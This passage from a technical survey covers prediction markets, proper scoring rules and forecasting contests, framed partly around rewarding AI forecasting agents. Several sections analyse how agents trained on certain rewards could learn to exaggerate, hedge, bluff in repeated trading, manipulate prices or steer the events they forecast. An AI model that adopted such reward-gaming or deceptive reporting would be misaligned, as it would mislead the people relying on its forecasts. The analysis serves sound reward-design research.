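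*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the best-known version, which uses the log score. A trader who moves the price from $q$ to $r$ receives $b\ln(r/q)$ if the event happens and $b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$ if it doesn't, where $b$ sets the scale. With $b=1$, these dollar amounts equal the changes in log wealth of a Kelly bettor with belief $r$ who bets at a fixed price $q$. Maximizing dollar profit with this market maker therefore gives the same incentive as maximizing log wealth at a fixed price.

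Traders don't need to deal with scores at all. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe an equivalent version in which the market maker sells contracts according to a cost function. If it has sold $x$ yes contracts and $z$ no contracts, the function for the logarithmic rule is

$$C(x,z) = b\ln\left(e^{x/b}+e^{z/b}\right).$$

Each trader pays the amount by which their order raises $C$. The current price of a yes contract is the derivative of $C$ with respect to $x$, which is $e^{x/b}/(e^{x/b}+e^{z/b})$.

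Suppose $b=100$ and the market maker has sold nothing yet, so the price is 0.5. A trader believes the event has probability 0.6. The first contract costs slightly more than 50 cents and is worth 60 cents to the trader, who keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6. This takes $100\ln 1.5$, or about 40.5 contracts, and costs $100\ln 1.25$, or $22.31. If the event happens, the contracts pay $40.55 and the trader gains $18.23. If not, the trader loses the $22.31. The table compares this with stopping earlier or later.

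| Price after the trade | Contracts bought | Cost (lost if no) | Gain if yes | Expected profit at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20.1 | $10.54 | $9.53 | $1.50 |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $2.01 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | −$0.24 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | $160.94 | $58.78 | −$29.11 |

A larger $b$ makes the price less sensitive to trades. With $b=1{,}000$, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 405 contracts and costs $223. A larger $b$ also increases the sponsor's possible loss. If the price starts at 0.5, the market maker can lose up to $b\ln 2$, which is $69 when $b=100$ and $693 when $b=1{,}000$. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that such a limit holds even if the traders are perfectly informed.

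Other scoring rules work as well as the logarithmic one. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) shows that, under mild technical conditions, every strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to a market maker with a convex cost function, and vice versa. The steadily rising price in the previous example comes from the Brier score. All these guarantees hold only for a single trade, or for a trader who treats each trade as the last, because a trader who expects to trade again may gain by bluffing.

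### Caution and limited budgets

A trader moves the price all the way to their belief only if they are risk-neutral and can afford to. Hanson notes that each further move requires more risk, so a risk-averse trader stops early. In the example with $b=100$, a trader who has $100 and values money logarithmically would stop at a price of about 0.55, even though they believe the probability is 0.6. With $1,000, they would stop at about 0.59.

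One remedy, which Hanson takes from earlier work on scoring rules, is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Everyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it, however cautious they are about money, so only the expected score matters. A designer who trains a model to maximize its average payment doesn't need the lottery, because that objective is already risk-neutral.

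Budgets hide beliefs in a similar way. Suppose each trader can lose at most $10. In the same market, a trader can then move the price from 0.5 to at most 0.548, whether they believe 0.6 or 0.9, so the new price gives only a lower limit on their belief. A second trader with $10 and the same belief can move it to 0.591, and if both believe 0.6, a third who agrees can move it the rest of the way to 0.6. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues prove in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) that budgets add up like this whenever a market prices each of several independent questions with its own logarithmic rule. They also discuss an earlier result by Fortnow and Sami that, for some prices, beliefs and budgets, a trader's best affordable trade does not move the prices towards the trader's belief. That can't happen with a single yes-or-no contract, where moving the price away from one's belief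 loses money on average. For such contracts, caution and tight budgets make a trader's belief look closer to the market price than it is.

### Profit on an order book

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders' own offers instead of using an automated market maker, though Polymarket started with one. Gu and colleagues give several reasons for matching offers: a sponsor would otherwise have to fund the subsidy for each of thousands of markets in advance, a cost function can't adjust to news as human traders can, and American derivatives rules are written for order books.

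On an order book, the extra cost of a large order depends on the offers that happen to be waiting, so it no longer matches any scoring rule. Gu and colleagues work out what connection between accuracy and profit remains. For every proper scoring rule they define a "proper bet", which depends only on the forecast and the price. For the Brier score, its size is proportional to the difference between the two. For the log score, it is the difference between their logarithms. Their main theorem breaks down the expected profit of such a bet:

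$$\text{profit} = \text{score gap} + \text{Bregman divergence} - \text{liquidity loss}.$$

The score gap is the forecaster's expected score minus the price's. The Bregman divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance. The liquidity loss is the extra cost when the order pushes the price up.

For a yes-or-no contract and the Brier score, the theorem is a rearrangement of the price-impact formula:

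$$(r-q)(y-q) = \frac{(q-y)^2-(r-y)^2}{2} + \frac{(r-q)^2}{2}.$$

Gu and colleagues add up the squared errors for both yes and no, which doubles the Brier score, and their bet takes a position of $2(r-q)$ on yes and the opposite position on no, so all their terms are four times as large as the ones here. In their version, a forecast of 0.9, a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.6 give a score gap of −0.16 and a divergence of +0.32. The expected profit is +0.16 if the order is too small to move the price.

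With an automated market maker that uses the matching score, the liquidity loss always equals the divergence, so only the score gap remains and the same forecast loses 0.16. On an order book, the forecaster breaks even when price impact uses up half the divergence. So whether a bad forecast on the right side of the price makes money can depend entirely on how many offers are on the book.

The theorem also guarantees that, if the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence, a forecaster whose expected score is better than the price's makes money on average. The forecaster can place the bet without knowing the true probability. For a single yes-or-no contract, any rule that buys when the forecast is above the price and sells when it is below provides this guarantee. The guarantee is harder to achieve with three or more outcomes. Gu and colleagues prove that any rule that provides it must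 essentially match the proper bet when the forecast is close to the price, except for the bet's overall size and riskless purchases of every outcome. They also prove that such a rule exists only for strictly proper scores.

One of their examples has three outcomes with prices of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecast is slightly closer to the true probabilities than the prices are, measured by squared distance, and the proper Brier bet makes an expected profit of 0.14. A Kelly bettor with the same forecast loses an average of 28 cents per dollar.

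Gu and colleagues correctly explain that the Kelly formula treats the forecast as the truth, but the choice of score also matters. Kelly betting corresponds to the log score, on which the forecast does much worse than the prices because it gives only 4% to the most likely outcome. In a market without price impact, a forecaster who beats the prices on the log score always has a positive expected profit from Kelly betting, since average wealth grows at least as fast as typical wealth. A forecaster should therefore choose a bet that matches the score on which their forecasts are better than the market's.

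All of this assumes that the agent holds its contracts until the event is decided. If it plans to sell them sooner, the next market price replaces the true probability in the formula. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.6 but expects the price to fall from 0.5 to 0.45 by tomorrow can expect to profit by selling today. An objective based on short-term trading profit therefore rewards forecasts of the price, which may differ from forecasts of the event.

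### Contrarianism or tolerance of error

Varying the forecast while keeping the price at 0.5 and the true probability at 0.6 can show whether the profit on the forecast of 0.9 gives an agent a reason to exaggerate.

| Forecast | Score gap | Divergence | Profit without price impact | Profit with a matching market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.015 | 0.005 | +0.02 | +0.015 |
| 0.60 | +0.02 | 0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
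| 0.70 | 0 | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.32 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The score gap is largest at 0.6, but without price impact the profit keeps rising up to 1. A model trained on the dollar profit from proper bets in a very liquid market would learn to exaggerate, so a "proper bet" is not a proper scoring rule. This doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues, who take the forecast as given and look for a reliably profitable bet, not for a reward that produces honest forecasts.

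The agent has an incentive to exaggerate when its reported forecast sets the size of its bet. If it always trades one contract, exaggerating neither raises nor lowers its profit. Dividing profit by the money spent also removes the incentive on a single question, because every forecast above the price then returns the same 20 cents per dollar.

The incentive to misreport can reappear when an agent bets on several questions. Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget between two contracts, both priced at 0.5, in proportion to its stated edge on each. It correctly believes that their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.55. If it reports these honestly, it puts two thirds of the money in the first contract and its expected return is 16.7%. If it instead reports a probability of 1 for the first contract, it puts 91% of the money there and its expected return rises to 19.1%.

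Even then, the agent gains only by exaggerating a disagreement it already has with the market. If it believes 0.6 and reports 0.1 just to oppose the market, the proper Brier bet loses 0.16 on average. If it thinks the price is right, every report has an expected profit of zero, before fees. Profit at a fixed price therefore neither rewards nor discourages baseless disagreement, whereas the Brier score penalizes it by the square of its size.

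### Errors that differ from the market's

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* argues for training a forecasting model to disagree with the market on purpose, by changing its training objective so that its errors become less correlated with the market's. The idea relies on an advantage that bettors have over bookmakers. A bookmaker has to quote a price for everything, and a bettor can then choose which side of each price to take.

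The linear bet shows why this can work. Let the price differ from the true probability by an error $e_m$ and the agent's forecast by an error $e_a$, both zero on average. The average profit is

$$E[(e_a-e_m)(-e_m)] = \mathrm{Var}(e_m)-\mathrm{Cov}(e_a,e_m).$$

The variance of the agent's error doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 0.05 for the market and 0.10 for the agent. If the errors are uncorrelated, the agent makes 0.0025 per question despite being less accurate than the market. With a correlation of 0.5 it makes nothing, and with a correlation of −0.5 it makes 0.005.

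This gives a trader a reason to value independent errors, but benefiting from them doesn't require dishonest forecasts. When the errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives 20% of the weight to the agent's forecast and 80% to the price. Its typical error is 0.045, smaller than that of either source alone. The blend is also always on the same side of the price as the original forecast, so an agent that trades one contract per question earns the same with either. The "bad" model was useful because it contained information that the price lacked, and an honest forecaster who sees the price can use all of that information.

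Negative correlation can be worth more, but with one contract per question, no agent can earn more on average than one that reports the true probability. After training for decorrelation, the model's stated probabilities are no longer its best estimates, so nobody should read them as beliefs.

### Scoring forecasts relative to the market

A designer can reward a model for knowing more than the market without having it trade. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents give probabilities on Polymarket questions. It avoids measuring agents by trading profit because profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. Its Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. For example, if the price is 0.60, the agent gives a probability of 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12.

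A score for beating the market might seem to encourage opposing it. But for an agent with belief $p$, the expected Alpha Score is

$$(q-p)^2-(r-p)^2,$$

and the report appears only in the second term. The agent does best by reporting its belief, exactly as under the ordinary Brier score. With a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, the honest report scores +0.01 on average, copying the price scores 0 and reporting 0.9 scores −0.08. The Alpha Score is the payment from Hanson's rule with the Brier score, with the market price as the previous report, except that the agent's forecast leaves the price where it was.

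The proof assumes that the agent can't influence the benchmark price. Foresight Arena's benchmark is the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the submission deadline, and its agents don't trade there as part of the contest. If an agent also traded there, it might gain by pushing the price away from the truth just before the deadline.

The score is also noisy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give its standard deviation on a single question as $2|q-r|\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, where $t$ is the true probability. In the running example this is about 0.098, almost ten times the expected score. An evaluator would need around 590 independent questions of this kind for an 80% chance of detecting the agent's advantage.

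Small changes to the formula can destroy the incentive to be honest. Suppose a designer divides the agent's Brier score by the market's on each question, instead of subtracting. At a price of 0.8, the market's score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the agent's errors count sixteen times as much when the event happens. An agent that believes 0.6 then does best to report 0.96, on the opposite side of the price from its belief. (Dividing one average by another over a large set of questions, as weather forecasters do, largely avoids the problem.)

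Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version might score only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market, to get more information per question. That could reward contrarianism. Suppose only disagreements of at least 0.05 count, and agents compete on their total score. An agent that believes 0.54 when the price is 0.5 scores nothing if it reports honestly, but scores 0.0015 on average if it reports 0.55.

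## Theory: contests, repeated trading and outside stakes

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. They may do better by misreporting if they have another goal, such as winning a prize for coming first, profiting on a later trade or achieving a particular market price.

### Prizes for the best score

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has probability 0.6, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.6, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.61, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Reporting 1 would win just as often, because the prize depends only on which score is better and not on the size of the Brier penalty. The rival can exaggerate too, and once both report 1, neither can improve its chances by changing its report.

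Real forecasters often care about their score as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model this mixture and find that competitive forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. A simple version shows how much. Let a forecaster with belief $b$ receive the Brier reward plus a bonus $B$ for beating a rival, whose report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of $r$ beats the rival with probability $r$ if the event happens and $1-r$ if it doesn't. The slope of the expected reward is then $2(b-r)+B(2b-1)$, and the best report is

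$$r = b + \frac{B}{2}(2b-1),$$

up to the limits of 0 and 1. With a belief of 0.6 and a bonus of 1, which equals the largest possible Brier penalty, the forecaster should report 0.7. With a bonus of 4 it should report 1. Only a forecaster with a belief of exactly 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate.

Events that this forecaster gives 70% will happen 60% of the time, so it will look overconfident even though its beliefs are calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that someone who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the simple version, a reader who knows that the bonus is 1 can turn the 0.7 back into 0.6. This stops working once reports hit the limit, because with a bonus of 4, beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to a report of 1.

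### Large contests

Moderate reports are less likely to win a contest when there are more forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has probability 0.5 and three people report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The person who reports 0.5 is exactly right but can't win, because one of the other two reports is always closer to the outcome.

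Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, analyze contests in which many forecasters share the same belief and all know it. If the contest is large enough, every forecaster reports either 0 or 1 in any stable set of reports. For example, if five forecasters all put the probability of an event at 0.6, three report 1 and two report 0. Each then has a 20% chance of the prize, since the three split a 60% chance and the two split a 40% chance. Someone who switched from 1 to 0 would split the 40% with two others, and someone who reported 0.6 would never win.

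Individual reports no longer reveal the belief, but the average of the five does, because three fifths of them are 1. The paper proves that this is approximately true of large contests in general. An organiser may therefore still get a good forecast by averaging the reports, but would learn only which outcome occurred from reading the winner's.

This result requires many forecasters relative to the number of events. With one event at a probability of 0.6, three forecasters are enough to rule out moderate reports. With ten such independent events, the theorem requires more than 9,500, because there must be enough forecasters to cover every combination of outcomes. Most forecasting contests have far more questions and fewer forecasters, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

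Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict American college basketball games. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview with the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry "with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". One interview can't show how common this is, but Landgraf's winning forecasts were not simply his beliefs about the games.

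### When the leader hedges

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that having many events in a contest does not guarantee honest forecasts, contrary to a long-held assumption that it would because luck averages out. A forecaster that is far ahead should move its reports towards its rivals', accepting a worse average score in return for a steadier one. The paper compares this to a leading sports team slowing the game down while the losing team tries long shots.

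In a contest of 25 events scored by squared error, one forecaster knows which outcome of each event has an 80% chance, and the rival always reports 0.5. If the better forecaster honestly reports 0.8, it wins if at most 8 of the likelier outcomes fail to occur, which happens about 95% of the time. If it reports 0.65, it wins with up to 10 failures, which raises its chance of winning to about 99%. Its expected squared error per event rises from 0.16 to 0.18, still below the rival's 0.25.

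Adding more events doesn't remove this incentive. In one case that Monroe and colleagues consider, there are at least 32 events, and the informed forecaster believes each has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. If everyone else reports roughly honestly, the forecaster does better by moving every report 0.2 towards 0.5 than by reporting close to its beliefs.

Monroe and colleagues also find a case in which honest reporting is nearly the best strategy. If two forecasters are about equally good and neither can predict the other's reports well, each extra point of score raises the chance of winning by roughly the same amount, so maximizing the chance of winning is almost the same as maximizing the expected score. With a larger group of good forecasters, each has to beat the luckiest of the others, and they conjecture that the incentive to exaggerate returns. They suggest that organisers reveal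 less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are ahead or behind.

The same prize can give a forecaster who is behind a reason to exaggerate and one who is well ahead a reason to hedge, so an observer can't tell from the rules alone which way a forecaster is misreporting.

### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can make honesty the unique best policy. Their solution is to let the scores set the odds of a lottery. Let $S_i$ be forecaster $i$'s score on an event, defined as 1 minus the squared error, and let $\bar S_{-i}$ be the average score of the other forecasters. With $n$ forecasters, the chance that $i$ wins is

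$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right).$$

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with how their score compares with the average of the others' scores. The chances always add up to 1, and none is negative because scores lie between 0 and 1. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the comparison with the others' average and used it to set payments.

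Honesty is optimal here, as in Hanson's market scoring rule, because a forecaster can't change the scores that the formula subtracts. In the two-person example, where both believe 0.6 and the rival reports it, an honest report wins half the time. Reporting 1 raises the chance of winning to 58% if the event happens but cuts it to 18% if it doesn't, for an average of 42%. The incentive to avoid small misstatements is weak, as under the ordinary Brier score. Reporting 0.7 still wins 49.5% of the time.

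The guarantee holds whatever a forecaster expects its rivals to do. Like Hanson's payments in lottery tickets, it also works for forecasters with any attitude to risk.

The drawback is that luck plays a large part in choosing the winner. With $n$ entrants, nobody's chance of winning a contest on a single event can exceed $2/n$. In a contest with 100 entrants, someone who is certain of the correct outcome while the other 99 are certain of the wrong one still has only a 2% chance of winning. For several events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, this rule gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly, and the probability that it picks the most accurate one approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

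However, the lottery needs a very large number of events. In the 2021 paper, Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many it takes to pick a forecaster whose mean squared error is close to the best. For 100 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 444,000 events. If everyone reported honestly, about 1,500 would be enough to pick the winner by total score. Both figures are upper bounds, but the paper also proves that the number of events the lottery needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, whereas the number needed under honest reporting grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

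Their alternative does not guarantee exactly honest reports. In one version, each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to $e^{\eta T}$, where $T$ is its total score and $\eta$ is a small number set by the organiser. Each event then changes the chance of winning only slightly, and almost in proportion to the score on that event, so reporting something far from one's belief is a mistake whatever the others do. The rule needs as many events as a contest among honest forecasters, up to a constant factor. It seems the better choice for most purposes, because an organiser can usually tolerate a small misstatement more easily than a randomly chosen winner.

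### Bonuses, thresholds and limited losses

Prizes, like some other rewards, pay for good results without equally penalizing bad ones. Economists call a reward convex if its slope increases with the result. The standard example is limited liability, where someone keeps gains but doesn't bear losses.

Putting a floor on a reward can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for beating the market's Brier score but sets negative rewards to zero, perhaps to stop bad luck from disrupting training. The agent believes 0.6 and the price is 0.5. An honest report earns 0.09 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, or 0.054 on average. A report of 1 earns 0.25 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, or 0.15 on average. Even an agent that thinks the price is exactly right can earn 0.125 on average by reporting 0 or 1, compared with nothing for agreeing.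 Unlike the Brier score or profit at a fixed price, this reward encourages baseless disagreement with the market.

A bonus for reaching a target instead changes how much an agent stakes. An agent has $100 and receives a bonus only if it ends with at least $200. It can buy a contract at 50 cents that it believes has a 46% chance of paying out. By its own estimate, staking everything loses $8 on average but gives it a 46% chance of the bonus, while not betting gives it no chance. Once it has $200, the agent should refuse even a bet with a large edge if losing would take it below the target, just as the leader of a forecasting contest should avoid risking the lead.

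Paying a manager a share of the profits has a similar effect. Suppose a manager bets $100 of a client's money and keeps 20% of any gain, while the client bears all losses. At a fair price $q$, the bet gains $100(1-q)/q$ dollars with probability $q$, so the manager's expected fee is $20(1-q)$ dollars. This fee is $2 for a contract at 90 cents, $10 at 50 cents and $18 at 10 cents. In each case the client breaks even on average before the fee, but the manager expects to earn the most from the long shot.

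Each of these agents bets like a variance-seeker because the shape of its reward makes such bets maximize its expected reward, not because it values risk itself. Its beliefs can also remain accurate, so it would have no reason to misreport a probability if the report were rewarded separately with a proper score.

Investment funds provide a natural test, because investors put a disproportionate share of their money into the funds with the best annual returns. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that those behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than those ahead. But Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured volatility with daily instead of monthly returns and did not find the effect. Although the incentive is clear in theory, fund data are weaker evidence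 for it than the basketball contest, where the winner described the strategy.

### Selecting the best of many

A contest can favour bad forecasts even if nobody behaves strategically. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Every contestant reported the true probability plus or minus a personal error, which ranged from almost nothing for the best to 0.3 for the worst. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

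This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. Worse forecasters do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are many of them. If all 100 events have a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25. A forecaster that randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 averages 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With reports of 0.3 or 0.7, the average is 29 and the standard deviation is 1.83, so the luckiest of many such forecasters can finish near 23.

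Aldous notes, however, that the winner was more often one of the better contestants when even the best had errors of at least 0.1 or so. The simulation assumes that contestants err independently, while people who read the same news tend to err in the same direction. Comparing contestants in pairs worked well throughout. A contestant with a typical error of 0.10 beat one with 0.15 about 78% of the time.

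For someone choosing among AI agents, the danger is greatest when there are many candidates, few questions and one winner. Keeping the best of 300 agents after 100 questions can select for bold errors even if every agent was trained on a proper score. Testing the leading few again on new questions would expose most of the lucky ones. (GRPO also compares answers within a group, but it uses the size of the score differences as well as the ranking, and a later section examines its effects.)

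### Trading more than once

The market scoring rule in the previous section makes honesty optimal for a trader who trades once. A trader who can trade again may prefer to mislead others first and then profit from correcting them. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) show in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that whether this is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related.

They distinguish two cases. In the first, traders have separate clues about a fact that is already settled. For example, customers who bought products from the same batch each know whether their own product broke, and they bet on whether the batch was made with poor materials. If they knew the quality of the materials, one customer's experience would not help predict another's. In the second, the clues are independent of each other and jointly determine the outcome, as when voters each know only their own vote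 and bet on who will win.

With the first kind of information, traders should immediately reveal what they know. The clues overlap, so whoever trades first takes profit that the other could have made. Suppose two traders each have a clue that is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and the price starts at 0.5. In a logarithmic market with $b=100$, the first to trade honestly expects to make $19 and the second $13. Chen and colleagues prove that if the clues are informative and different clues lead to different beliefs, honest trading is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader gains by deviating alone.

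With the second kind, the clues are worth more together than apart, so a trader can earn more by waiting. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin flip, and a contract pays $1 if both coins land heads. The price starts at 0.25. If both trade honestly, the first expects to make $22 and the second $35, because the second can combine both results. If each trades only once, it is therefore better to go second.

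Alice can bluff if she trades once before Bob and once after him. Suppose she has tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. She can honestly move the price to 0, or bluff by moving it to 0.5, as she would if she had heads. Bob knows that she might be bluffing. If he has tails, he moves the price to 0. If he has heads, he moves it to the probability that Alice really has heads, since that is now the probability of two heads.

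Chen and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first trade must be either honest or a pretence of heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one third of the time when she has tails. A move to 0.5 then means that she has heads with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/2\times 1/3}=0.75,$$

so Bob moves the price to 0.75 if he has heads. The table gives Alice's profits when she has tails and $b=100$.

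| Alice's first trade | Profit on first trade | Profit on last trade if Bob has tails | Profit on last trade if Bob has heads | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, to 0 | $28.77 | $0 | $0 | $28.77 |
| Bluff, to 0.5 | −$40.55 | $0 | $138.63 | $28.77 |

The two strategies pay the same, so Alice is willing to mix them. If Bob trusted her completely, he would move the price to 1, and she could make an unlimited profit by moving it back to 0, so complete honesty can't be an equilibrium. The price is misleading until her last trade. After she moves it to 0.5, the chance of two heads is only 0.375. Her last trade corrects the price because she has nothing left to gain from deceiving anyone.

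Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the profits and losses on later trades as one remedy. In the example, if Alice's last trade counted for half as much, she would bluff one time in fifteen instead of one in three. They prove that in a two-trader market with repeated discounting, the gap between the price and the probability implied by all the information shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. Without discounting, when independent clues are combined and trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

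That leaves open whether the price eventually reflects the traders' combined information. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that it does for a broad class of contracts, even though traders may bluff or delay. The exceptions are contracts for which all the traders can agree on a price that their combined information contradicts. For example, suppose a contract pays if Alice's and Bob's coins match, and each sees only their own coin. Whatever that coin shows, each thinks the chance of a match is 0.5. Neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5, although together they know whether the coins match. The contract on two heads doesn't have this problem, because a trader with tails knows that it is worthless.

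These results concern markets with a subsidised market maker. In an order book, traders have an even stronger reason to hold back. If they are all rational and risk-neutral and share the same prior beliefs, they infer from any offer to trade that the other side knows something, and in theory nobody trades. Real markets avoid this because some people trade for reasons other than information, and someone with exclusive information can then profit by releasing it gradually. An agent trained on profit over many trades could learn to do the same. Its early trades would then understate or even contradict its beliefs, and this strategic misreporting requires no preference for risk or for opposing the market.

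### Traders who profit from the price itself

Some traders care about the price for reasons outside the market. A campaign might want its candidate to look popular, or an agent might receive a reward that depends on tomorrow's price. Suppose a trader believes 0.6 and gains $1 for every percentage point by which the price rises. In a logarithmic market, the best final price $r$ for a trader with belief $p$ and an outside gain of $k$ dollars per unit of price satisfies

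$$r-p=\frac{k}{b}\,r(1-r).$$

With $k=100$ and $b=100$, the trader pushes the price to about 0.775. Compared with stopping at 0.6, this lowers the trader's expected trading profit by $7.62 and brings in $17.46 more from the outside stake. A heavily subsidised market is harder to distort. If the market maker is ten times as large, with $b=1{,}000$, the trader stops at about 0.623.

The standard reply to worries about manipulation is that other traders can profit from the manipulator's losses. In this example, another trader who knows that the probability is 0.6 can move the price back from 0.775 and expect to earn the $7.62 that the manipulator gave up. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) extends the argument to traders who have to pay for information. If other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, its trades act like noise and make informed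 trading more profitable. More people may then find it worthwhile to become informed, which can improve average accuracy.

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants were given an incentive to push the price up. These participants made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was no less accurate. The others knew that manipulators were present, which made it easier to adjust than it might be in a real market.

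Field evidence is less reassuring. Chen and colleagues described earlier studies in which some manipulations succeeded and several failed. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later, and they were smaller in markets with more traders or an outside source of probabilities. Correction thus depends on informed traders noticing the error in time and having enough money to fix it. In the example above, the trader who moves the price back loses about $26 if the event happens. If the reward depends on the price at a known deadline, the correction may come too late.

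### Forecasters who can influence the event

The analysis so far assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. An agent that can influence it has another way to profit. In the logarithmic market with $b=100$ and a price of 0.5, a trader who can secretly guarantee the outcome can earn up to $69 by buying the right contracts first. The trader can earn this much whether it makes the event happen or prevents it.

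Proper scores have the same weakness. A forecaster with an accurate belief of 0.6 has an expected Brier reward of −0.24. If it can make the event certain or impossible, it can honestly report that and receive the maximum reward of 0. The score guarantees that the agent reports its probability truthfully but gives it a reason to make the world more predictable.

Sometimes the forecast itself changes the probability of the outcome. Suppose that predicting a bank's failure scares off depositors, so that a published forecast of $r$ makes the probability of failure $0.4+0.3r$. A forecast of about 0.571 is self-consistent, because it produces that same probability. But the expected Brier reward is highest at a forecast of 0.625, which produces a probability of only 0.5875. Overstating the risk pushes the probability further from one half, which makes the outcome more predictable, and this raises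 the expected reward by more than the forecast's small error lowers it.

*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. The paper also proves that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. Where possible, it is safer to score forecasts that nobody acts on before the event is decided.

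## Simulated markets: does accumulated wealth reward accurate belief?

A reward can shape a population of agents even if none of them learns. In a market where agents keep their winnings, those that bet well grow richer, place larger bets and have more influence over the price, while the others have less. If wealth reliably went to the agents with the most accurate beliefs, a designer could select for accuracy by running a simulated market long enough and keeping the richest agents.

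### The price as a weighted average

Suppose every trader follows the Kelly rule and together they own $1. Trader $i$ owns $w_i$ and believes the event has probability $p_i$. As in the earlier example with $60 on yes and $40 on no, each trader can divide all their money between the two contracts in proportion to their belief. In total, $\sum_i w_ip_i$ goes into yes contracts and the rest into no contracts. At a price $q$ this buys $\sum_i w_ip_i/q$ yes contracts and $(1-\sum_i w_ip_i)/(1-q)$ no contracts. Every yes contract needs a no contract on the other side, so the two numbers must be equal, which gives

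$$q=\sum_i w_ip_i.$$

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

How the price averages traders' beliefs depends on their attitude to risk. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) gives an example of five equally rich traders with beliefs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. If they are Kelly bettors, the price is 0.52. If they maximize expected wealth, two stake everything on yes and three stake everything on no, and the price is 0.40. The trader who believes 0.9 then has no more influence on the price than the one who believes 0.6.

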